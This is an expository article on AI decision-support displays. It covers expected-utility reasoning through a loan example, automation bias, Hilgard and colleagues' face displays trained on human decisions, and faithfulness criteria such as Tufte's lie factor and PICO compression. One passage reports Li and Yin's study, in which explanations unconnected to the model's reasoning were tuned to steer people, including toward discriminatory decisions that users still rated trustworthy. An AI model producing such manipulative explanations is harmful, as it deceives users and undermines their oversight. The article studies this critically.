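# Faithful and misleading displays in AI decision support

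## How a display shapes a decision

AI decision support is the use of software, usually a trained model, to inform a choice that a person still makes. For example, a doctor might read a risk score for a patient in the emergency room, or a pilot might read a warning about ice on the wings. Some systems recommend an action. Many others show the person a chart, a summary picture, a reconstructed scan, or a coloured flag beside a name. A *display* is whatever the person sees when deciding, and the *user* is that person.

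Users rarely see all the data behind a display. Software selects, condenses and draws the data, and users base their choices on the result. Researchers who study whether users should rely on a display take many of their terms from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. A single loan application is enough to introduce these terms.

### From the world to the action

A loan officer must approve or refuse an application for a $10,000 loan. She would like to know whether the applicant will repay, but nobody can know that yet. Decision theorists call such an unknown fact the *state* of the world. The bank has records that bear on it: income, length of employment, debts relative to income, and the loan's term and interest rate. These records, as the system receives them, are the *input*. The software encodes the input as a *representation*, typically a shorter list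 of numbers, and uses that list to produce the display. The officer looks at the display, forms a belief about the applicant, and approves or refuses the loan.

Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, describe loan approval in nearly these terms, and they built a system that learned its loan displays from people's responses. As a chain, the sequence runs:

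world → input → representation → display → belief → action

The machine controls the middle of the chain, and the officer carries out the last two steps. *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid* (Kale, 2025) distinguishes these two steps. The officer first interprets the display to judge the state of the world, then chooses an action based on that judgment and what she wants. Kale observes that visualization researchers have mostly studied interpretation and have given much less attention to what users want.

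### Choosing under uncertainty

Before the officer opens the file, she can sensibly believe that the applicant will default with a probability of 15 percent if 15 of every 100 applicants at her branch default. That is her *prior* belief. A *signal* is anything she then observes that tends to go with one state more than another, so a display is a signal. Her belief after she takes the signal into account is her *posterior* belief. *Utility* is a number for how good the decider considers an outcome, measured here in money. The bank gains $1,000 if it lends and the applicant repays, loses $4,000 if it lends and the applicant defaults, and breaks even if the officer refuses.

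Suppose the display is a small line chart of the applicant's income over the past year, and the line either holds steady or falls. The bank's records of 100 past applicants look like this:

| Income line | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 17 | 9 | 26 |
| Steady | 68 | 6 | 74 |
| All | 85 | 15 | 100 |

This applicant's line falls. Of the 26 past applicants with a falling line, 9 defaulted, so the officer's posterior belief in a default should be 9/26, or about 35 percent. (This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, done by counting.)

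The expected-utility rule then tells her what to do. For each action open to her, she multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by its posterior probability and adds up the results. She takes the action with the highest total:

expected utility of an action = Σ P(state | display) × utility(action, state)

The expected value of approving is 17/26 × $1,000 − 9/26 × $4,000, a loss of about $731. Refusing is worth zero, so she should refuse. With a steady line, the probability of default would be 6/74, about 8 percent, and approving would be worth about $595. The two choices are worth the same when the probability of default is 20 percent.

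By the same arithmetic, the chart is worth $190 per application to the bank. Without it, the officer would do best to approve everybody, because at a 15 percent risk each approval earns the bank $250 on average. With it, she refuses 26 applicants in 100, and the bank earns $44,000 on the other 74, or $440 per application. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of difference the value of information, meaning how much better an ideal reader does with the display than without it.

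A change in utility can reverse a decision without any change in belief. If collateral cut the bank's loss on a default to $1,000 and the risk stayed at 35 percent, approval would be worth about $308, and the officer should approve the applicant she has just refused.

Real officers don't calculate like this. Kim, Walls and Krafft (2019), in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, found that people reading a simple chart revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule predicts, but departed from it when the data came from a large sample. Wu and colleagues use the ideal reader only as a benchmark, and their method doesn't depend on people behaving like one. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should judge a choice by the information the person had, not by how things turned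 out. By this standard, an officer who approves an applicant at an 8 percent risk and then sees a default has had bad luck but made no mistake.

### Why every display omits something

A loan file can hold dozens of fields, and applicants may differ on every one. A flat chart can show only some of them, using two axes, colour, size and a few other devices. People can take in even fewer, and Hilgard and colleagues cite this limited ability to handle many variables at once as a reason to favour sparse representations. Showing the entire file would not solve the problem, because the officer would then choose which fields to read herself.

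Because a display omits information, different inputs can produce the same picture. In *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) drew a bar chart in which one product outsells another, then showed several quite different datasets that produce exactly those bars. In one dataset, a single extreme value creates the whole gap. In another, the gap comes from a figure that someone may have entered repeatedly by mistake. The loan officer would face the same difficulty if her display showed an applicant's average monthly income as a bar. A bar at $4,000 fits both an applicant who earned that amount every month and one whose pay fell from $5,000 to $3,000 over the year.

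How much an omission matters depends on the decision. Wu and colleagues consider someone deciding whether to salt a parking lot overnight. The forecast low is always 5°C on average, but the spread around that average varies, so the chance of freezing ranges from under 1 percent to about 16 percent. Leaving the lot unsalted on a freezing night loses 100 points and salting it needlessly loses 10, so salting is worthwhile once the chance of freezing passes roughly 9 percent. An ideal reader who can see the spread on the display salts the lot when the spread is wide and loses 5.69 points a night on average. An ideal reader who sees only the average temperature never salts and loses 7.96 points, the same as someone with no display. The average is correct every night but doesn't help with this decision, though it might be all someone needs to choose a coat.

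### Displays and bare recommendations

A bare recommendation omits nearly all of the input. The officer sees only the word "refuse" instead of the income chart. Hilgard and colleagues point out that even a predicted probability reduces the whole input to a single number, which limits the user's room to apply judgment and outside knowledge. Suppose the officer has learned in an interview that the applicant's pay fell during parental leave and has since gone back up. She can discount the falling line if she sees the chart, but if she sees only "refuse", she can't tell whether the fall in pay was the reason.

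Recommendations are quick to read and spare the user chart-reading and arithmetic, but they cause trouble when they are wrong. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions, nine with no aid, nine with a status display (which reports a condition), and nine with a command display (which prescribes a response). Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had a command display. The groups were small, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the parental-leave case, because a pilot who sees only the instruction has less to check it against.

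A recommendation can also arrive too late to affect a decision. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made time-critical medical decisions with no AI support, with an AI synthesis of the information, or with the synthesis plus a recommendation that appeared after the case narration ended. In 103 of the 306 decisions where a correct recommendation was due, the participant answered and moved on before it appeared, so any help from the system came from the synthesis alone.

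The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI.

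Displays can also cause automation bias, since an officer who sees no red flag on a file may stop looking for problems. European lawmakers seem to have had this in mind. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly where the system supplies "information or recommendations" for human decisions.

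### Where the chain breaks

Data may misrepresent the world before it is plotted. McNutt and colleagues describe a dataset on world energy use that lacks many of its records for 2012. If an analyst adds up the countries' energy use, the total appears to plunge that year. If the analyst averages it instead, the average appears to jump, because the only countries with figures for 2012 belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies that use more energy than the rest. A plotting program can draw both charts without error. In a loan file, an unrecorded debt might cause the same kind of problem.

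The display may also misrepresent sound input. The same dataset shows average life expectancy rising by 4 percent between 2000 and 2011 while energy use rose by 30 percent. McNutt and colleagues plot the two together with one vertical axis starting at 55 instead of zero, and the lines appear to rise at a similar rate. In the loan officer's case, the software might fill gaps in a pay record with the yearly average and draw a steady line where data is missing.

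The decision also depends on how the officer reads the display. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four points where a person can fall short of the ideal reader, and all four apply to a loan officer. She may start from a wrong prior, believing that defaults are rarer than 15 in 100. She may fail to see how steeply the line falls. She may see it but revise her belief too little. Or she may arrive at the right belief and still choose badly, for instance by approving the loan because repayment is the more likely outcome, at 65 percent, without considering how much a default would cost.

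A display can also serve someone else's purpose without a fault at any of these points. For example, a broker who earns a commission on every approved loan might choose which charts the loan officer sees.

These failures make it necessary to distinguish true content, true belief and good action. The bar showing an average income of $4,000 for the applicant whose pay slid to $3,000 has true content. An officer who assumes from it that the pay was steady holds a false belief, puts the risk at 8 percent instead of 35, and approves a loan on which the bank should expect to lose money. A more careful officer notices that the bar gives no information about the trend and keeps her prior estimate of 15 percent. She holds no false belief but still approves the bad loan.

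A good action can also come from a false belief. If the officer misreads the falling line and puts the risk of default at 90 percent, she refuses the loan, as she would have done at 35 percent. Both beliefs would produce the same entry in a log of approvals and refusals, so Wu and colleagues suggest that experimenters offer a finer range of responses than yes or no, or ask people directly what they believe.

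## Training a display on people's decisions

Hilgard and colleagues involved users in training a display, rather than waiting to test it on them once it was finished. They had people make decisions with the display, used those decisions to retrain the network behind it, and repeated the cycle several times. They presented the method, called "Mind Composed with Machine", at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2021.

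"Composed" is used here in its mathematical sense, meaning that the output of one function becomes the input of another. In an ordinary neural-network classifier, the early layers turn the input into a list of numbers and the last layer turns that list into a prediction. Hilgard and colleagues replaced the last layer with a person.

### How the method works

A past loan application, x, has a known outcome, y, which is either repayment or default. A network called the *embedding*, written φ, turns x into a short list of numbers, z, called the representation. A drawing program then turns z into a picture. A person looks at the picture and takes an action, a, such as approving the loan. The *loss*, ℓ(y, a), measures how bad that action was given the outcome. In the loan experiment, the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so a bad approval and a mistaken refusal count equally.

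Only the embedding learns. The designers choose the drawing program in advance, and training settles which numbers go into it. If h stands for the way a person gets from the representation to an action, the goal is to find the embedding's parameters, θ, that give the smallest total loss over past cases:

minimise over θ: Σ ℓ(yᵢ, h(φ_θ(xᵢ)))

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The training program works out how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It calculates the change in loss by multiplying three rates of change: how z changes with θ, how the action changes with z, and how the loss changes with the action. When a person chooses the action, the second rate is missing, because nobody has a formula for how a loan officer's answer would shift if a face on her screen smiled 1 percent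 more. She can also only approve or refuse, so a tiny change in the picture usually won't change her answer.

Hilgard and colleagues therefore train another network to imitate the users. They call it "h-hat", after its symbol ĥ, and it serves as a *human surrogate*: it takes z and predicts what people will decide. Because the surrogate is a formula, the program can calculate the missing rate of change from it. Training then goes round in a loop:

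1. Draw a sample of past cases and make a display for each with the current embedding.
2. Show the displays to people and record their decisions.
3. Fit the surrogate to those decisions.
4. Hold the surrogate fixed and adjust the embedding so that the surrogate's predicted decisions match the true outcomes more often.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new embedding.

Step 3 uses the decisions people made, including their mistakes, while step 4 uses the correct decisions. The loop is necessary because step 4 changes the displays. The surrogate has learned only how people respond to the old displays, so its predictions become less reliable as the new ones differ more from them. Training still makes progress with an imperfect surrogate, as long as its gradients move the embedding towards displays on which real people make fewer errors.

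The method assumes that people read a display in a stable way. If users adapt to a display over time, h stands for the habits they end up with. Hilgard and colleagues also warn that training may stop at a display that is better only than similar ones, and that an unusual group of users in one round could leave later users with a poor display.

### Scatterplots

The simplest experiment used clouds of 40 points in three-dimensional space. Each cloud formed an X or an O when seen from the right direction, but looked like noise from most other directions. The display was a flat scatterplot of the cloud, and the embedding controlled only the angle of view. Twelve computer science students labelled plots as X or O in rounds of 15, and the system retrained between rounds.

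In the first test round, which used an arbitrary angle, the students averaged 68 percent correct. By the fifth round they averaged 91 percent, and three-quarters of them had reached 100 percent. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The students never received feedback on their answers, and after a full training phase they did only 3 points better in the first test round than in the first training round.

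A projection that suits a machine may be useless to a person. Hilgard and colleagues show one starting projection on which a machine classifier made no errors but people could make out nothing. After training, most plots looked like an X and an O, but some reflected the individual student's habits. A student who associated straight lines with the letter X could end up with a projection that merely put many of an X's points in a line, and would then answer correctly without seeing an X.

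### Faces for loan applications

For a more realistic task, Hilgard and colleagues used about 95,000 past loans from the lender Lending Club, roughly half of which had defaulted. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected about 5,000 decisions. Participants saw the most informative fields of an application next to a face, which they knew to be an "algorithmic assistant" and not the applicant. A quiz screened out anyone who misunderstood this. The software made each face by morphing pictures of a single actor along dimensions such as happiness, trustworthiness, apparent age and direction of gaze. Nobody told participants what the expressions meant.

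After six rounds, each with new participants, accuracy on test loans stood as follows. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Who decided, and with what | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People with the application data only | 0.575 |
| People with the data and a trained face | 0.69 |
| People with the data and a predicted probability | 0.70 |
| The machine alone | 0.73 |

The faces helped a great deal, but a plain number helped just as much, and the machine would have done better on its own. Hilgard and colleagues wanted to find out whether an abstract picture could convey advice at all, not whether it could beat the number. They expected non-experts to follow a machine's prediction.

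In the early rounds, before training, the faces were arbitrary, and people who saw them did worse than people who saw only the data. The people who saw faces were evidently acting on expressions that carried no information about the loan.

#### The reconstruction penalty

If accuracy were the only goal, the embedding could reduce every application to one of two faces, one for "approve" and one for "refuse". Hilgard and colleagues call this "binarizing". The display would then be a bare recommendation with a face on it. To prevent this, they added a *decoder*, a network that tries to rebuild the application from z, and they penalised the embedding for the decoder's errors:

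total loss = α × decision loss + (1 − α) × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the real application and the decoder's version of it. A smaller α makes the embedding keep more detail, so two applicants who both deserve a refusal can still get different faces, but it also makes the decisions somewhat less accurate. Hilgard and colleagues reset α in every round after looking at how much each improvement in reconstruction would reduce accuracy.

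The penalty rewards detail that a network can recover from z, but it does not guarantee that a person looking at the face can recover any of it.

#### What the faces conveyed

To test whether the faces conveyed only a yes or no, Hilgard and colleagues shuffled them among applications for which the surrogate predicted the same decision. Accuracy fell, which shouldn't have happened if the faces conveyed nothing more. The faces could still have conveyed a probability, since shuffling would scramble that too, but other measurements make this less likely. No single facial dimension accounted for more than 36 percent of the variation in people's average responses, while the numeric prediction accounted for 73 percent among people who saw it.

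Hilgard and colleagues also tried to predict each field of the application from z with simple linear models. They scored these models by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a model that does no better than always guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse. R² was 0.79 for the interest rate and 0.57 for the length of the loan, but only 0.23 for annual income and 0.13 for length of employment. It was −0.21 for negative public records, although the paper describes them as mildly informative on the basis of that score. The ratio of debt to income, at −0.03, was not recoverable at all, so an officer would learn almost nothing about an applicant's debts from the face.

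The code had little to do with what the expressions usually mean. Length of employment showed up almost entirely in the avatar's apparent age, and the code barely used anger. One participant thought happier faces meant the applicant was more likely to repay. Another found some of the faces "disingenuously happy" and off-putting.

In the avatar group, 83 percent of users said they relied on the data at least as much as on the advice, against 47 percent of those who saw numeric predictions. Showing advice as a face might leave people more room to think for themselves, but the evidence is weak. Users who said they relied mainly on the data also became more accurate as the faces improved, and by the second round they were outperforming people who had no advice. Hilgard and colleagues acknowledge that these users may have misreported their method or been influenced by the faces without noticing.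 It is also possible that only people who were good at reading the data kept relying on it as the advice got better.

### Simulated doctors with extra information

Users sometimes know things that the machine doesn't, like the loan officer who has heard about an applicant's parental leave. Hilgard and colleagues used simulated doctors to test whether a display could let users apply such knowledge.

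In the simulation, a doctor judges the risk to a patient arriving at an emergency room. The machine has four yes-or-no facts: diabetes, cardiovascular disease, race and income level. The doctor also knows how long the patient's condition progressed before arrival, on a scale from 0 to 3. True risk is the sum of diabetes, cardiovascular disease and this delay, and a total above 3 counts as high. Race and income aren't part of the sum, but they correlate with the delay, so a machine that can't observe the delay predicts better by including them. The display shows a risk score and the weights behind it.

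Suppose a patient has diabetes, no cardiovascular disease and a delay of 2. The true total is 3, which is not high. An ordinary model might give a score of 2.5, because the patient's race and income suggest a delay of about 1.5. A doctor who then adds the actual delay counts it twice, gets 4.5 and wrongly treats the patient as high-risk. If the model gave weight only to the two diseases, its score would be 1, and the doctor would get 3.

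Hilgard and colleagues wrote four rules for how doctors use the delay and trained a display for each. The surrogate never received the delay itself, so it used the patient's known outcome as a clue to it. The ordinary model scored 0.890 by itself, and with the doctors the results were:

| How the simulated doctor uses the delay | With the ordinary model | With the trained display |
|---|---|---|
| Adds it, but less readily when the score leans on race or income | 0.894 | 1.00 |
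| Does the same with only a rough idea of the delay | 0.891 | 0.951 |
| Never adds it | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Always adds it | 0.674 | 1.00 |

The scores are perfect because the simulation defines risk as an exact sum and gives the doctor the missing term. No real doctors took part, and real doctors may not follow any of these rules. But the simulation does show, regardless of the exact figures, that a model can predict worse by itself and still lead to better decisions if it leaves out what the user will supply.

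### What the training objective leaves out

In all three experiments, the loss compares an action with an outcome and has no term for whether the user's belief is true. The loan officer who believed a 35 percent risk was 90 percent still refused the loan, so training would give full credit to the display that misled her. The reconstruction penalty compares the input with what a decoder recovers, so it doesn't measure the user's belief either.

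Hilgard and colleagues recorded approvals and refusals and asked participants how they had decided, but not how likely they thought a default was, so the experiments can't establish what participants believed. With answers to that question, they could have fitted a surrogate to predict beliefs, then penalised displays that led to false ones. They ask anyone who deploys such a system to align its goals with the user's, but the loss has no term for this.

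### Later systems

More recent work shows that the results depend heavily on the target given to the surrogate. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) studies explanations that score how much each feature of a case contributed to an AI recommendation. Li and Yin fitted surrogates to the decisions of 272 people across four tasks, including predicting someone's income and whether a defendant would reoffend. They then used the surrogates' gradients to alter the scores until the predicted human decision matched a target. The altered scores had to support the AI's recommendation on balance but were otherwise unconnected to its reasoning, because the procedure started from random numbers and never used the AI model.

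When the target was a good estimate of the right answer, people were significantly more accurate than with standard explanations in three of the four tasks. In a separate evaluation, Li and Yin set discriminatory targets, such as a high income for every man and a low one for every woman, and decisions became significantly less fair in three of the four tasks. Participants in both evaluations rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the genuine ones. In *Decongestion by Representation* (2023), the target is a benefit to the market as a whole. A system chooses which features of an item to show so that simulated users don't all pick the same things.

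In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered images without collecting any human responses for training. As a surrogate for people, they used a vision network whose classifications already resembled people's, and they changed each image to make the network more confident of the correct category. In a photograph of one moth species, for example, this enlarged the spots on its wings. Novices trained first on easy, enhanced images and then on harder, less altered ones. On unaltered test images, their margin above chance was 33 to 72 percent larger than that of novices trained on ordinary images. The enhancement requires the correct label, so it suits teaching but can't help a doctor with a new, undiagnosed case.

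*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for people's accuracy at the moment of decision. Its display is a short list of written hints, such as "look for informal phrases". Participants used the hints to judge whether a person or an AI had written a social-media post. Shu and colleagues first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints from leading language models. Accuracy was 51.3 percent, barely above chance.

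Shu and colleagues fitted a surrogate to these decisions and then used it to train a language model by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries several outputs and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For each post, the model wrote eight hint lists, and the surrogate scored each list by how likely a reader would be to answer correctly. This kind of training doesn't need gradients through the reader, but it still needs a surrogate because people could not read and respond to every list the model tries. Unlike Hilgard and colleagues, they fitted the surrogate once and collected no new decisions from people during training.

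In a randomised experiment with 693 new participants and 7,455 judgments, the trained hints led to an estimated accuracy of 63.7 percent. The best alternative, which used the same procedure but with decisions from a language model instead of people, reached 55.1 percent. That model was right 76.4 percent of the time in the reader's role, far more often than the volunteers, so a surrogate fitted to its answers was poor at predicting what would help them. Hints trained to score well with an AI judge did worst, at 51.0 percent.

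The experiment had no group without hints, so it can't show how much the trained hints help compared with reading the post unaided. The hints' wording can also give the answer away. For a post whose writer is "pumped but pretty nervous too", a hint about neatly balanced emotional contrasts suggests an AI author, while a hint about informal, emotive language suggests a human one. In the first round of data, people identified AI-written posts 65.3 percent of the time when the hints leaned towards AI and 37.3 percent when they leaned towards a human. Some of the gain may therefore come from readers picking up the answer a hint implies. If so, giving readers a model's answer outright might make them more accurate, since a comparison model that Shu and colleagues trained to classify posts directly was right 85.7 percent of the time.

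## What it means for a display to be faithful to its input

People judged loans more accurately with trained faces on the screen, although the faces preserved little about an applicant's income and nothing about the ratio of debt to income. Whether such a display counts as faithful to its input depends on what "faithful" means, and it can mean at least four things:

- *Recoverability*: a reader can reconstruct the input from the display.
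- *Non-fabrication*: nothing appears in the display that the input lacks.
- *Proportionality*: differences in the picture match differences in the data.
- *Decision-sufficiency*: the display supports the same best action as the full input, for a stated task.

A display can meet one of these standards and fail the rest.

### Recoverability

Nguyen and Eades (2017), in *Towards Faithful Graph Visualizations*, study drawings of graphs, which are networks of points joined by links, such as people linked by friendships on a social network. They call a drawing method faithful if it is *injective*, meaning that it never turns two different graphs into the same picture. Someone who knew the method could then, in principle, work out the original graph from its picture.

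Nguyen and Eades give the example of edge bundling, which gathers neighbouring links into thick strands to tidy a crowded drawing. They altered almost 10 percent of the links in a graph and bundled both versions, and the two pictures came out identical. Bundling makes the overall pattern easier to see, but readers can no longer follow individual links between nodes. *GraphTrials* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in drawings meant to prove to a viewer that a graph has some property. Its layouts made the property easier to check than standard layouts did, but they were somewhat less faithful.

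Almost every useful summary fails this standard because it leaves out some of its input. A gauge that shows only the chance of frost leaves out the rest of the forecast, but that chance may be all someone needs to decide whether to salt a parking lot.

A display can produce a different output for every input and still be useless or misleading. If a bank's software printed each loan file as a barcode, every file would have its own pattern and a scanner could read back every field, but the loan officer would learn nothing by looking at it. If the software instead charted income upside down and left the axis unlabelled, each income history would still produce its own line, but she would mistake a fall for a rise.

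### Non-fabrication

Jock Mackinlay, who built an early program for designing charts automatically, wanted a chart to convey all the facts in a dataset and nothing more, according to *An Algebraic Process for Visualization Design* (Kindlmann and Scheidegger, 2014). This means that readers must be able to recover every fact in the dataset from the chart, without the chart showing anything that isn't in the data.

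Graph drawings can easily break the second demand. Confluent drawing merges links into shared curves, like railway tracks. Nguyen and Eades show a case where a viewer can trace a curve between two nodes that no link joins. Another technique, edge concentration, adds small boxes where many links meet, and a newcomer could mistake the boxes for extra nodes. A viewer who knows the convention would read them as junctions, so whether the drawing shows something that isn't in the input depends partly on the viewer.

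A display can add nothing to its input and still leave out something important, as a blank screen does, or the $4,000 bar for the applicant whose pay was falling. Banning additions can also rule out a better display. Kindlmann and Scheidegger plot two samples from the same population, and the most noticeable peaks and valleys are accidents of each sample. Smoothing adds something to the samples, but the smoothed curves look alike and give a truer impression of the population's shape.

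### Proportionality

Tufte (1983), in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*, states the best-known rule for statistical charts: the size of a mark, as measured on the page, should be directly proportional to the number it stands for. He measures violations with the *lie factor*:

lie factor = size of effect shown in the graphic ÷ size of effect in the data

Tufte treats a factor below 0.95 or above 1.05 as substantial distortion. His extreme example is a newspaper graphic of fuel-economy standards. The standard rose from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon, or 53 percent, but the lines representing it grew from 0.6 to 5.3 inches, or 783 percent. The factor is 783 divided by 53, or 14.8.

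Suppose a bank branch approves 52 loans in March and 56 in April, and a chart shows the two months as bars that start at 50. March's bar is 2 units tall and April's is 6, a rise of 200 percent. The number of loans rose by only 7.7 percent, so the lie factor is 200 ÷ 7.7, or 26.

For two bars, the formula simplifies to the first value divided by its distance from the baseline, which here is 52 ÷ (52 − 50) = 26. With a baseline of zero the factor is 1, and with a baseline of 2.5 it reaches Tufte's upper limit. The second value cancels out, so the factor would still be 26 if April's total were 80.

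The lie factor also depends on how one measures an "effect". In *Computing Lie Factor by Dividing Percentages*, a letter on Tufte's website, Lebedev (2001) argues for comparing ratios instead of percentage changes. The fuel-economy lines grew 8.83-fold while the standard grew 1.53-fold, so the factor is 5.78 by his method, compared with the 14.8 that datavis.ca's *The Lie Factor* gives as Tufte's figure. A reader replied that Tufte invented the measure and may define its terms. By Lebedev's method, the bars for 52 and 56 have a factor of about 2.8, which would rise to nearly 10 if April's total were 80. Whether a larger rise makes the distortion worse therefore depends on the method, and a lie factor is hard to interpret without its formula.

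Tufte considered measuring what people perceive instead of what is printed. Experiments suggested that perceived area grows roughly as actual area raised to the power 0.8, so a circle with four times the area of another looks only about three times as large. To make it look four times as large, a designer would have to give it about 5.7 times the area, which would produce a lie factor of nearly 1.6. But the exponent varied by about 0.3 either way, and perception also changed with experience and context. Tufte therefore chose to measure the printed graphic, and recommended plain tables for 20 numbers or fewer. His measure can't establish how far a truncated axis misleads readers, which has to be tested by experiment.

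A chart can also satisfy Tufte's rule and still create a false impression. One of his examples plots Nobel Prizes by decade at the correct heights, but the last interval covers only four years, so the American line appears to plunge. Adjusted to a full decade, the line would have risen sharply.

The rule fails for quantities with an arbitrary zero. When a patient's temperature rises from 37°C to 39°C, a bar drawn from zero grows by about 5 percent, or by less than 4 percent if the chart uses Fahrenheit. A nurse would barely notice the fever on either chart, and a baseline near normal body temperature would make it easier to see.

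### Algebraic conditions

Kindlmann and Scheidegger offer a more general test, which compares changes in the data with changes in the picture. Let α be a change to the data and ω the change it causes in the picture. Let r be the step that encodes data in the computer, and v the step that draws the result. The same data can have more than one encoding (a set of countries has no natural order, but a file must list them in some order), so the encoding step appears twice, as r₁ and r₂:

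v ∘ r₂ ∘ α = ω ∘ v ∘ r₁

Each side of the equation is read from right to left. On the left, the data is changed by α, then encoded and drawn. On the right, the original data is encoded and drawn, then the picture is changed by ω. Both sides must produce the same image. Kindlmann and Scheidegger set three conditions on how α and ω should correspond, and name the ways a display can fail them.

| Condition | Requirement | Failure | Example of failure |
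|---|---|---|---|
| Representation invariance | If the data stay the same, so does the picture | *Hallucinator* | On a crowded map of taxi pick-ups and drop-offs, the dominant colour depends on which dots the program draws last |
| Unambiguous data depiction | If the picture stays the same, so do the data | *Confuser* | A chart of nested rectangles looks the same for two different hierarchies |
| Visual-data correspondence | Important changes in the data match noticeable changes in the picture, and vice versa | *Jumbler*: an important change in the data has no clear visual counterpart | Turning every height on a map into an equal depth doesn't swap the colours for their opposites |
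| | | *Misleader*: an obvious change in the picture reflects a trivial or obscure change in the data | Adding links that leave a network's ranking intact rearranges the whole drawing |

Unambiguity is close to Nguyen and Eades's injectivity, but Kindlmann and Scheidegger count a change as invisible if a viewer effectively can't see it, even if a few pixels differ. Invariance rules out fabrication that comes from how a computer happens to store the data. Correspondence includes proportionality as a special case. With bars that start at 50, doubling a value from 52 to 104 makes its bar 27 times as long, so a simple change in the data has no simple counterpart in the picture. A misleader is a flaw in the mapping from data to picture, so a chart can have one without misleading anyone.

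No chart meets all the conditions for every possible change. *What are Table Cartograms Good for Anyway?* (2021) argues that every visualization has both hallucinators and confusers. For instance, reordering the axes of a radar chart changes the area it encloses. *Teru Teru Bōzu* (2023) finds hallucinators in raincloud plots, which combine several pictures of one distribution. A line can be much longer or shorter for the same data, depending on which interval the designer chooses to draw.

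*What are Table Cartograms Good for Anyway?* recommends minimizing hallucinators and choosing confusers to suit the task. Kindlmann and Scheidegger likewise accept a flow map that doesn't show speed if its readers care only about the pattern of directions. Someone still has to decide which changes in the data matter, because the algebra doesn't determine this.

### Decision-sufficiency

One way to settle it is to name a decision and keep only what bears on it. A display d(x) of an input x is decision-sufficient if the best action given the display is also the best action given the full input, for every input the system may receive:

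best action given d(x) = best action given x

"Best" means highest in expected utility. For the loan officer, approving is best when the risk of default is below 20 percent. A light that used everything in the file to estimate that risk, and turned green below 20 percent and red above it, would therefore be sufficient for her, even though it would leave out nearly all of the file.

The light is no longer sufficient if collateral changes the stakes, or if the officer knows something that isn't in the file, such as the reason for a fall in pay. A sufficient display can also contain false content, such as an exaggerated risk, as long as the best action stays the same.

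### PICO and the invented face

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2021), in *Pragmatic Image Compression for Human-in-the-Loop Decision-Making*, apply this last idea to image compression. Ordinary compression, such as JPEG, is designed to keep a picture looking the same while using fewer bits, whereas their method, PICO, is designed to keep the user's actions the same. It may change the picture drastically, as long as the user does what she would have done on seeing the original.

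PICO doesn't know the user's task, and the designers need not write it down. It learns which details matter from people's responses, in four steps:

1. For each image, toss a coin to decide whether a user sees the original or a compressed version, and record what she does.
2. Train a network, the *action discriminator*, to look at the original image and the user's action and estimate the probability that she saw the original.
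3. Train a second network, the *image discriminator*, to give the same estimates from the original and compressed images, without seeing the action.
4. Adjust the compressor so that the image discriminator rates its output as more likely to produce the behaviour of someone who saw the original.

Suppose users see a photograph of a woman in glasses and must say whether her eyes are covered. Those who see the original answer "covered". If compression removes the glasses, users answer "not covered", which indicates to the action discriminator that they probably saw a compressed version. If compression changes only her hair colour, they still answer "covered", and their answer doesn't help the discriminator distinguish the two versions. The compressed image is not an input to the discriminator, so it can penalise only changes that alter users' behaviour.

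For the same reason, the action discriminator can't train the compressor directly. Training the compressor requires calculating how a change in the compressed image would change the score, but the action discriminator's score doesn't depend on that image. Step 3 supplies this connection through *distillation*, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another.

The invented detail comes from a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images of, say, faces or cars. The model represents each image as a list of features. PICO transmits the features that matter most for behaviour and fills in the others at random, with values plausible given the ones it sent. The user therefore sees a whole, realistic face instead of a blurred one.

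Reddy and colleagues tested PICO with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. When users checked whether eyes were covered, PICO kept eyeglasses and randomised faces and hair. When they checked for head coverings, it kept hats and randomised the eyes. When they picked out cars that looked cheaper than $20,000 from a catalogue, it kept each car's shape and sportiness but randomised its paint and background. When they sorted the same kinds of pictures into dark and light cars, it kept the colour and randomised how expensive the car looked.

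PICO needed up to two to four times fewer bits than the comparison methods. It used far fewer bits than JPEG at JPEG's lowest quality setting, and it matched users' normal responses more often than JPEG on faces, about as often on handwritten digits, and less often on cars.

In a fourth study, 12 people steered a car in a video game using images compressed to 85 bits per frame, half of what the full set of features required. PICO kept the upcoming bends and discarded the road farther ahead. All 12 drove farther than they did when the system chose features at random, and on average they did about as well as with uncompressed images. One driver described a mutual understanding about "what it would show me to make me turn", which sounds more like obeying a signal than reading a scene.

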